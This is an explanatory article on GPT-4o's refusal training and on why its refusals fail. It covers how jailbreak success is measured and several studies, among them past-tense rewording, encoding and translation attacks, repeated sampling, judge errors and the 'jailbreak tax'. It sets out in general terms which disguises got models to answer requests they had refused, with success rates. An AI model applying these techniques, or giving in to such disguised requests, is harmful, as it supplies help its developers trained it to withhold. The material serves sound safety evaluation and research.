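# How unfamiliar and adversarial requests get past the refusals of GPT-4o and similar models

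## How was GPT-4o trained to refuse, and which requests lie outside that training?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The companies that build the models also teach them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. This is called refusal training. It works fairly well on direct requests, which state their harmful purpose plainly. It works less reliably when someone translates the same request, encodes it, sets it inside a story or spreads it over a long conversation. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model should only read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows those instructions instead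 of its user's or developer's.

Researchers have tried many jailbreaks on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because a single neural network handles text, images, audio and video. OpenAI has not published the examples that taught GPT-4o to refuse. The model's main safety document, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), is mostly about speech and refers readers to the safety sections of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for the handling of forbidden text. Any account of GPT-4o's refusals therefore relies on what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4.

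### From broad text to trained refusals

In pretraining, the first stage, GPT-4o learned to predict a very large body of data that included public web pages, code, mathematics, licensed data, images, audio and video. The text and speech data extended to October 2023. OpenAI used classifiers to remove some hateful, violent and weapons-related content, but it did most of its safety work later because filters are poorly suited to harms that depend on context. For example, a page on how a poison acts could help a toxicologist, a novelist or a murderer. Pretraining produces a model with very wide abilities and no particular tendency to refuse.

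In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to a broad set of prompts. People write some of these answers and existing models write others, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the GPT-4o versions in ChatGPT were trained. Refusal training starts at this stage, because some prompts ask for things that the developer's rules forbid, and the good answer to those is a refusal. For GPT-4, OpenAI also added machine-written demonstrations of the refusal style it wanted.

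Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns from rewards instead of imitating examples. People rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI told its contractors to reward refusals for certain kinds of prompts.

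OpenAI found GPT-4 "still quite brittle" after this training. The model misbehaved on prompts where the labellers' instructions had been vague, and an early version also refused innocuous requests. OpenAI therefore added a further source of reward, based on a classifier that used a written rubric to sort each answer into types, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, or forbidden content. GPT-4 then earned reward for refusing prompts that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for answering those it knew to be safe.

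Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, published a later form of this method from inside OpenAI. The total reward for an answer *c* to a prompt *p* is a sum:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

The first term is the score from a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness. Each φ is a number describing the answer, such as a grader model's estimate of the probability that the answer contains an apology, scolds the user or complies with the request. The weights *w* are fitted to make the better of two answers to each prompt outscore the worse by a set margin. The better answer to a request for criminal advice is a short apology and a plain statement that the model can't help. For self-harm it is a warmer refusal, and for a harmless question it is one that answers the question. OpenAI wrote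 in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o came out between those two models, so it was very probably trained with these rewards too.

Refusal is thus only one of several things the training rewards, and the others can outweigh it. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 showed how easily the balance can shift, although the problem was flattery, not refusals. Among other changes, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became markedly more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

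### A finite set of examples

All of this training relies on a small number of examples. In their experiments, Mu and colleagues used about 6,700 conversations as safety prompts, including harmless ones that the model should answer. In a comparison run where human labellers supplied the safety data, that data made up about 3% of the fine-tuning examples and 1% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. These models were experimental, and the largest was about the size of GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the figures for GPT-4o.

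There is no practical limit to the ways of making a forbidden request. Combining 100 forbidden requests with 50 languages, 20 formats and 20 pretexts gives two million possibilities, even before adding a second turn of conversation. Nobody can label them all, so the developer relies on the model to learn what the training examples have in common. But the examples have several things in common. Suppose every harmful prompt in training were a plain English question. A model that refuses harmful requests would then get the same reward as one that refuses plain English questions about harmful subjects, and only an unfamiliar request would show which of the two the training had produced.

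OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) later made much the same criticism of the methods then in general use. Those methods used written safety rules only to produce labels and never gave the model the text of the rules, so it had to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples". OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on the rules themselves.

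Most of the prompts in GPT-4's alignment data came from real users who had consented, and OpenAI added others from its own attack testers, public datasets and other models. It also paid labellers to try to get around the model's rules and trained on the results. This made GPT-4 more robust, but OpenAI said it did not fully solve the problem of jailbreaks. Most of the alignment data was in English. OpenAI had some evidence that the safeguards carried over to other languages but acknowledged that it had not tested this robustly.

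Refusal training needs examples of what to answer as much as examples of what to refuse. Mu and colleagues' first training run on human safety data produced a model that had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the test set, because the reward model had seen too few low-rated refusals of harmless prompts. The GPT-4 team had models rewrite forbidden prompts into similar ones that asked for nothing forbidden, then checked that GPT-4 did not refuse them. Refusing a request that the rules allow is called over-refusal, and much of the difficulty of refusal training is reducing it without letting harmful answers through.

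### The safeguards in the August 2024 system card

According to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI relied mostly on post-training (everything after pretraining) to prevent harmful outputs. It also added a moderation classifier, a separate model that flags harmful text. In voice conversations, the classifier checked a transcript of both the user's speech and GPT-4o's, and could block the reply. For typed text, the GPT-4 report presents such classifiers mainly as a way for OpenAI to monitor users, whom it might then warn, suspend or ban, and as a service that developers could add to their own products. On that description, a typed jailbreak had to overcome GPT-4o's trained refusals more than any filter.

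OpenAI also brought in more than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Together they spoke 45 languages, and they worked from early March to late June 2024. The first ten tried single exchanges with an early version. Later groups of 30, 65 and 65 held conversations of several turns, the last group through the finished phone app. OpenAI turned their findings into tests, and in some cases into synthetic data aimed at the weaknesses. OpenAI had asked them to focus on what speech made newly possible, so their work is weaker evidence about typed requests than its size suggests.

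On OpenAI's existing text safety tests, GPT-4o scored 0.95 for "not unsafe", meaning that about one answer in twenty contained forbidden content, and 0.81 for "not over-refuse", meaning that it refused about one harmless request in five. An automatic classifier graded the answers. The appendix to the GPT-4o system card reports higher text scores of 0.99 and 0.91 for the version then in production, and 0.99 and 0.89 for the new voice model answering in text. OpenAI did not explain the difference.

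These averages depend heavily on which prompts are included, as Mu and colleagues' results for three ways of training the same large model show. They used the same two measures but defined "not unsafe" as the share of answers free of forbidden content, whether or not the prompt was harmful.

| Training | Not unsafe: human judges, mostly harmless prompts | Not unsafe: automatic judge, unsafe prompts only | Not over-refuse: human judges |
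|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 69.3% | 98.1% |
| Human-labelled safety data added | 100% | 99.8% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 96.0% | 97.0% |

The model in the top row was trained without safety data. It scored 93.6%, not far below GPT-4o's 0.95, on a set where 283 of the 353 prompts were harmless, but only 69.3% on 790 real user prompts that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. The prompts and judges differ between the columns, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. OpenAI did not give the number or mix of prompts behind GPT-4o's 0.95, and without the mix, readers cannot treat that score as a refusal rate.

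The card also does not report how many of the test prompts, if any, were disguised, or what happened when a tester reworded a refused request and tried again. A single average also gives a mildly improper answer the same weight as a dangerous one. The appendix partly addresses this with separate text scores for serious categories. For the new model, these range from 0.97 for non-violent crime to 1.0 for violent crime, extremist propaganda and self-harm instructions.

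### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers often explain a successful jailbreak by calling the request out of distribution, meaning its form or context differs from the examples used in safety training. The phrase covers three different situations.

Some requests are unusual in form, such as those in a rare language, odd spelling, a code or a noisy recording. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests written in a common computer encoding. They reasoned that large models learn to read this encoding during pretraining, while the safety data probably contains nothing like it. They used the term mismatched generalisation for cases where a model can handle inputs that its safety training does not cover. Abilities can also grow quickly from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in the GPT-4o system card that GPT-4 scored 27.4% and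 GPT-4o 71.4% on a school science test translated into Amharic. Those scores don't show whether GPT-4o's refusals in Amharic improved to match.

OpenAI found that refusals learned from text largely carried over to speech, with GPT-4o scoring 0.93 for "not unsafe" in speech and 0.95 in text. Post-training had included audio, so speech was not wholly new to the model, but the result is still evidence that changing a request's form does not always get it past refusals. However, the GPT-4o System Card also gives anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor sound quality and interruptions seemed to make the model's safety behaviour less reliable.

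Other requests use ordinary wording in an unusual context. They may arrive late in a long conversation, inside a piece of fiction, or under a system message, which is the text an operator uses to set a chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI's example of a jailbreak in the GPT-4 report used hostile system messages. Unusual contexts are harder to train for than unusual spellings, because context can change the right answer. As OpenAI pointed out, a death threat is unacceptable from a children's chatbot but may be fine as a line in a story. A model that ignored context altogether would therefore make other mistakes.

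In the third situation, inputs are out of distribution because of how they were selected, whatever they look like. Wei and colleagues allow their attacker to choose each new variant of a request after seeing how the model answered earlier ones. If a model wrongly answers 5% of ordinary harmful prompts, an attacker who tries a few hundred and saves the ones it answers will soon have a collection on which the model fails every time, even though each prompt resembles ones it refuses. A score like 0.95 describes performance on prompts drawn the way the test set was drawn, so it doesn't apply to prompts an attacker has selected this way.

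Real attacks often combine all three, so a study that reports only that its prompts were "out of distribution" doesn't show which one got them past the model's refusals. The three also need different remedies. A developer can add more languages and kinds of conversation to the training data. But if an attacker keeps searching for requests the model fails to refuse, adding examples mainly prolongs the search, unless the model has learned something more general from them.

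### Inferring what the training data lacked

Outsiders cannot see GPT-4o's safety data, so they have to infer whether a given request resembles it. Wei and colleagues wrote only that encoded requests were "likely" absent from safety data. Later papers have not got much further. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons refusals fail as insufficiently understood and treats mismatched generalisation as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the failures to safety training that overfits to the patterns in relatively limited data. This explanation is plausible and fits the small datasets that Mu and colleagues described, but it is still an inference for any model whose data is secret.

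When a model fails to refuse a request, it is circular to conclude from the failure alone that the request was out of distribution, then use that conclusion to explain the failure. A request that closely resembles the training data may also get past refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on attempts to get around its rules and still did not stop jailbreaks, so some successful attacks may well have closely resembled examples in the data. Competing objectives could better explain those cases, with refusal conflicting with something else that training rewarded, such as following instructions.

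Better evidence comes from keeping the harmful request the same and changing one feature of its form, so that any difference in the answers must come from the form. Wei and colleagues did part of this by starting with requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in testing, so the developers had at least prepared for the topics. Training a model on safety data that the researchers control would give even cleaner evidence, because they would know what the model had and had not seen. Researchers can't do this with GPT-4o.

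### Which GPT-4o, and can anyone still test it?

"GPT-4o" names a series of models. Between May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, each with new post-training. It also offered programmers snapshots, which are fixed versions whose behaviour should stay the same. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-4o*, lists three, dated May 13, August 6 and November 20, 2024. The name "gpt-4o" now points to the August snapshot, but in June 2024 it must have pointed to the May one, the only one of the three that existed then.

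OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to the company's announcement (OpenAI, 2026). Programmers' access was unchanged at first but is now ending too. An August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave October 23, 2026 as the closing date for the original May snapshot, which is no longer on the company's list of upcoming closures. The August and November snapshots, and customized versions built on them, will close on January 14, 2027.

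Researchers can now repeat an experiment on the May 2024 snapshot only by using a later one, and if the result changes, the cause may be the model, the judge or chance. If a paper names only "GPT-4o", readers have to guess the snapshot from the paper's date, and the snapshot behind a result from the ChatGPT website is even harder to identify. From mid-January, except for developers who may arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI, researchers will have only the saved answers from earlier studies. They will be able to regrade those answers by a new standard, but not ask the model new questions. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, don't have this problem as long as somebody keeps a copy.

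## How do researchers decide that a refusal has failed?

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a prohibited answer within a stated number of attempts. The rate depends on which requests the researchers try, how many attempts they allow for each, and who or what judges the answers. Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so the researchers also have to choose the score above which an answer counts as a failed refusal.

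The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading because the rate counts requests, not attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Someone who sends a thousand messages about one forbidden request and gets one prohibited answer has a rate of 100% on that request. Papers on jailbreaks often compare rates that were measured differently. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to preferring a new medical treatment because more patients were alive two years after it than three years after the old one. The jailbreak papers also seldom define what kind of answer should count as a failure, so there is no standard to check the judge's decisions against.

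### Request sets

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests from 2023, contains many near-duplicates, so some researchers use a subset of 50. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, print the subset they used, which is still repetitive. Three of the 50 requests are about breaking into government databases and three are about making bombs or other explosives, so those two topics can move a model's score by 12 percentage points.

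HarmBench followed in 2024 with 400 test requests, sorted by subject and type, and a classifier trained to judge the answers. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, offered a shared request set and standard evaluation tools. StrongREJECT, from the same year, has 313 requests and a judge that later researchers have also applied to other request sets.

A request set can also contain requests that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 requests that another team, Chu and colleagues, had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them on the first try without any disguise, and more than 80% in some categories, because some of the requests were not clearly harmful. One request in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also compared the ten requests about political activities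 with OpenAI's policy. By their reading, answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. An answer to an allowed request shouldn't count as a failed refusal, since declining it would be over-refusal.

### One attempt or many

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Suppose that request *i* has a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of getting a prohibited answer on any single attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the expected attack success rate over *n* requests is

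$$\text{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The average single-attempt success rate is not enough to calculate the share of requests on which an attack will succeed after repeated attempts. Suppose the average is 10%. If every request has a success probability of 0.1, 20 attempts will succeed on 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> of the requests, or about 88%. If instead half the requests have a probability of 0.2 and the other half never get a prohibited answer, the average is still 10%, but 20 attempts will succeed on only about 49% of requests, because they succeed on nearly all of the first half and none of the second. For a given average, any variation between requests lowers the many-attempt rate, so applying the average to every request overestimates it.

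Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the unevenness with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large *k* this gives

$$\text{ASR}(k) \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The speed of the climb depends on α. A small α means that many requests have a probability close to zero, and the rate then rises slowly. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values the researchers used in a simulation, the average single-attempt rate is 9%. The rate reaches about 50% after 20 attempts, 80% after 200 and 92% after 2,000. In tests on real attacks, they used 100 attempts per request to predict the rate at 1,000, with an average error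 of less than 2 percentage points, against 12 for a simpler method.

The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini with the HarmBench requests, and the one that did worse on a single attempt overtook the other within 15 attempts. A ranking based on one attempt is therefore a poor guide to which attack would work better for someone who can automate thousands.

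Comparisons between attacks are badly misleading when one gets more attempts than another. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their attack on one version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and 31% for a rival attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new attack had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

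A fair comparison would also include repeating the plain request, because a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the 160 policy requests to a small Llama 2 model with the randomness turned up. After 50 answers per request, the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had tried on the same model reached 88%, though with a different judge. Some of the 160 requests were the harmless ones, so part of the 83% isn't failure. Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result from more clearly harmful requests. Llama 2 gave no prohibited answers when asked each of the 50 AdvBench requests once. When they asked for 100 answers to each, at an ordinary level of randomness, a strict judge found at least one prohibited answer for half of the requests. When the researchers read the answers informally themselves,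 they put the share at about 42%.

The formula doesn't cover attackers who rewrite each attempt after reading the last answer, since their attempts are no longer independent. Some researchers also require more than one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, so the rate falls as attempts increase. That is a sensible measure of an attack's reliability, but it doesn't matter to an attacker who needs only one answer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, report on both reliability and single successes. They take ten answers to each disguised request and call the average score the jailbreak's strength and the best score its success, with 0.5 as the threshold.

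### Judges

The simplest method is to search an answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count the refusal as failed if none appear. This is fast and consistent, but it detects only the absence of familiar refusal wording, so it also counts gibberish or a polite answer to some other question as a failed refusal.

The StrongREJECT judge was an attempt to fix this. A language model reads the original request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With *r* equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, *s* for specificity and *c* for convincingness, the score is

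$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Any refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. If the threshold for a successful attack is a score above 0.5, an answer rated 3 on both scales just misses it, with exactly 0.5. One extra point on either scale raises the score to 0.625, and the attack succeeds. Under its instructions, the judge must choose the higher rating when unsure and treat an answer with nothing relevant or specific as a refusal.

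Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight attacks against three small open-weight models. They tested each model on the 50 AdvBench requests, so every figure below is a share of 150 cases.

| What the attack changes | Phrase list | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates the request into a rarely used language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Has an attacker model revise the request repeatedly | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
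| Sets the request inside layers of fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Adds persuasive arguments | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nothing (direct request) | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the phrase list and last under the rubric. The researchers read the answers from Vicuna, one of the three models, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The classifier scored translation far higher than the rubric did and fiction far lower, so neither is consistently stricter. These results don't prove the rubric right. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on a different model from the one its inventors had tested, and did not check its verdicts against human labels. They also gave the attacks different numbers of attempts, so the table is better for comparing judges than attacks.

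*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to check judgements of jailbreak success against human labels. The researchers wrote 60 harmful requests, ten in each of six categories, disguised them with 11 jailbreak methods, and sent the results to GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. They threw out answers with stock refusal phrases and labelled the remaining 330 by hand. An answer counted as a success only if the model had understood the original request and answered it completely. The published accuracy figures imply that only 73 answers (22%) met this standard. The other 78% did not give the attacker what the request asked for, even though they contained no stock refusal phrases.

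Existing judges gave very different results on these answers. The precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report imply that StrongREJECT's judge flagged about 8% of the answers, a HarmBench judge 34%, and the judge from a benchmark called JailbreakRadar 92%. StrongREJECT's judge missed about three-quarters of the real successes. It was right 81% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would have been right 78% of the time. Huang and colleagues ran most of the judges on GPT-4o mini, so some might have done better on the models their designers had chosen.

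The researchers' own judge, also called JailMeter, first removes anything in an answer that is unrelated to the original request. One step extracts the relevant passages, and two others score the extract for relevance and brevity and send it back for improvement. A final step decides whether what remains fully answers the request. JailMeter agreed with the human labels 97% of the time, compared with 88% for the final step on its own. The comparison favours JailMeter somewhat, because the same team chose the standard, applied the labels and designed the judge to fit it. The standard is also debatable, because it would not count half of a dangerous recipe as a failed refusal, which may be the wrong rule for the most serious subjects.

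A low attack success rate can reflect a model's poor ability rather than good refusal training. When Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, smaller ones sometimes had lower success rates than larger ones because they couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions and produced muddled answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models to 100 HarmBench requests. Under its looser standard, an answer counted as harmful if the model showed it was willing to comply, even partially or with instructions that wouldn't have worked. A version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful. By the paper's counts, the human labelers agreed with the judge in only 1,437 of their labels, or 22%.

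The researchers then gave four other judges a balanced selection of answers, half harmful and half harmless according to the human labels. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The selection left out everything the first judge had passed as safe, including most of the obvious refusals, so this result doesn't measure their error rate across all answers. But once one judge has flagged an answer, a second judge's verdict adds surprisingly little information about whether it is harmful. Polling several judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests they were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels.

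Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of an answer could raise the share of harmful answers a judge model missed by up to 24 percentage points. Giving judges better instructions may not help much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 judge models with different definitions of safety, using human-labelled data in five languages, and found that the judges mostly kept to their built-in idea of what was unsafe. This makes it harder to use them to check whether a model broke a particular developer's rules.

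### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it. Let *p* be the true success rate, *s* the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *f* the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{observed}=p\,s+(1-p)\,f \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p=\frac{\text{observed}-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of failed refusals, wrongly flags 10% of acceptable answers, and reports a failure rate of 20%. The true rate is (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 12.5%. More than a third of the flagged answers are acceptable, even though the judge classifies 90% of each kind of answer correctly. The result is also very sensitive to the share of acceptable answers that the judge wrongly flags. With the same reported rate, the true rate would be about 18% if that share were 5%, and less than 7% if it were 15%.

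It is hard to find *s* and *f* for a given set of answers because both vary with the model and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models actually fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But one model appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook an older model's distinctive way of answering safely for harmful help. The model was Claude 2.1, and the judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

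False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and checks 50 independent answers per request, it will report success on about 39.5% of requests even if the model never gives prohibited help. Researchers therefore need error rates for the whole procedure, including the choice of the best answer, and not just for single answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. The attack had the highest reported success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. The paper suggests collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first.

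### Answers that neither refuse nor help

A model that complies with a request may still give a wrong answer. An attack can lower the quality of the model's answers, and researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. The loss is hard to measure on harmful requests. Grading a bomb design, for example, takes expertise, and researchers would also need a version of the model that never refuses to know how good the design would have been without the attack.

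Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using questions with known answers. They took school mathematics and biology questions and made Llama models refuse them, either with an instruction or with fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, they reworded sums so that they concerned bombs or drugs, which set off the refusals the model already had. They kept only sums that the model could still solve when the subject was unicorns or potions, to make sure that the strange wording wasn't itself the problem. They then applied eight attacks and calculated

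$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after the attack}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The accuracy after the attack covers only questions that the model did not refuse, so a weak attack doesn't automatically have a high tax.

The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. When the attack used another model to keep rewriting the request, Llama lost up to 91% of that accuracy, which would leave it solving about 8% of the problems. Filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions did little harm to accuracy, but in some tests it seldom got past the refusal. Two rewriting attacks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time and reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. Across attacks, there was no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how much accuracy the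 model lost.

A plain instruction cancelling the ban restored the Llama model's full accuracy, so the loss came from the attacks and not from teaching the model to refuse. In one example about drug shipments, the jailbroken model laid out its reasoning in detail but misapplied a series of pay raises and arrived at a difference of 7 kilograms instead of 20. A judge looking for specific and convincing text might well have given that answer a high score. Huang and colleagues found that attacks which restate or split up a request often change its meaning, so the model answers a question the attacker didn't ask.

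### Do stronger models lose less?

Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax did not fall with model size. It was about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion from newer models. The researchers, all at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced outside attackers, including government testers and people paid to find weaknesses. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encoded the text, and the other nine used methods such as role-play. To imitate an attacker who keeps adjusting the question, the researchers asked in ten ways, for instance with a request to reason first, and kept the best score. They did the same for the undisguised questions.

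Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the models, lost an average of 33.1% of its original score (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points) when set to think for as long as possible before answering.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5, original | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 (maximum thinking), original | Opus 4.6 (maximum thinking), jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
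| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Two-thirds of the loss for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios, and its average loss on the other four sets is only about 3.5%. Without the extra thinking, its average loss across all five sets is about 11%, based on the paper's figures, which is close to that of Opus 4.5.

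Much of the difference between the models seems to come from how well they can decode the disguised question. In transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that success at decoding the question was closely correlated with success at answering it. Opus 4.5 could decode several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that added more text generally reduced accuracy more. Accuracy also tended to fall more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions of fact, though five question sets are too few to confirm this difference.

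Zhu and colleagues may disagree with Nikolić and colleagues less than it seems. The worst losses Nikolić and colleagues found came from attacks in which a language model rewrites the request, and Zhu and colleagues included none of these. All 28 of the jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues tested wrap or encode the question by a fixed recipe, so a model that can undo the recipe recovers the original question. The two teams also tested different families of models. The newer results are good evidence that a strong model can decode a disguised question and still reason well, but they don't show that it would do equally well when the attack has garbled the question.

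Zhu and colleagues chose science questions because many of the jailbreaks had been aimed at safeguards against biological weapons. A computer can also check the answers to ordinary questions, and a model will answer them without a jailbreak, which gives a score for comparison. But the model has no reason to refuse these questions, so the results can't show how often the jailbreaks get past refusals, or how much a model would leave out if it complied with a dangerous request only partly. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current safeguards. Choosing the right option from a list is also easier than writing a working plan, where one wrong step can make the plan fail. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. They still advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, which seems safer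 given how little the strongest model's performance drops.

Jailbreaks may affect performance on longer tasks differently. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training open-ended biology tasks that involved using tools and delegating work to other copies of the model. Nine of the jailbreaks cut its score by an average of 40%. The researchers had to adapt these attacks from ones designed for single questions, and a more skilled attacker might well have reduced the score less.

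## What did GPT-4o do when refused requests were reworded?

Rewording is about the simplest thing a person can try after a refusal, since it needs no code, fictional setting or long conversation. Of three studies that tested it on GPT-4o, one put requests into the past tense, another asked questions on closely related points, and the third made small changes of phrasing. In each study, GPT-4o refused nearly all of the original requests but answered some of the reworded ones. A single reworded request succeeded 57% of the time in the past-tense study, but only about 4% of the time in the other two.

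### Putting requests into the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, ten in each of ten categories. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reworded each request as a question about how people had done such a thing in the past. The researchers allowed 20 attempts per request, each with a new rewording, and counted the attack as successful if a judge flagged at least one answer. They asked the judge to compare each answer with the original request, so an answer that suited only the milder historical question was not supposed to count.

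With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate on GPT-4o was 1% for direct requests, 57% with one past-tense rewording and 88% with 20. The researchers repeated the test on other models and with two other judges, Llama 3 70B (an open-weight model) and a list of stock refusal phrases.

| Target model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama 3 judge | Past tense, phrase list | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
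|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 73% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% | 11% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 77% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 82% | 56% |

The reworded columns allow 20 attempts. Llama 3 8B had some extra help, because the researchers gave it a system message that encourages refusals.

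Rewording requests in the past tense worked more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model it had largely replaced, but an older attack worked much less often. The older attack adds a string of odd characters to the request. Other researchers had computed the strings on a different model. As scored by the Llama judge, the strings worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently dealt with a known attack without making the model more robust to a new one.

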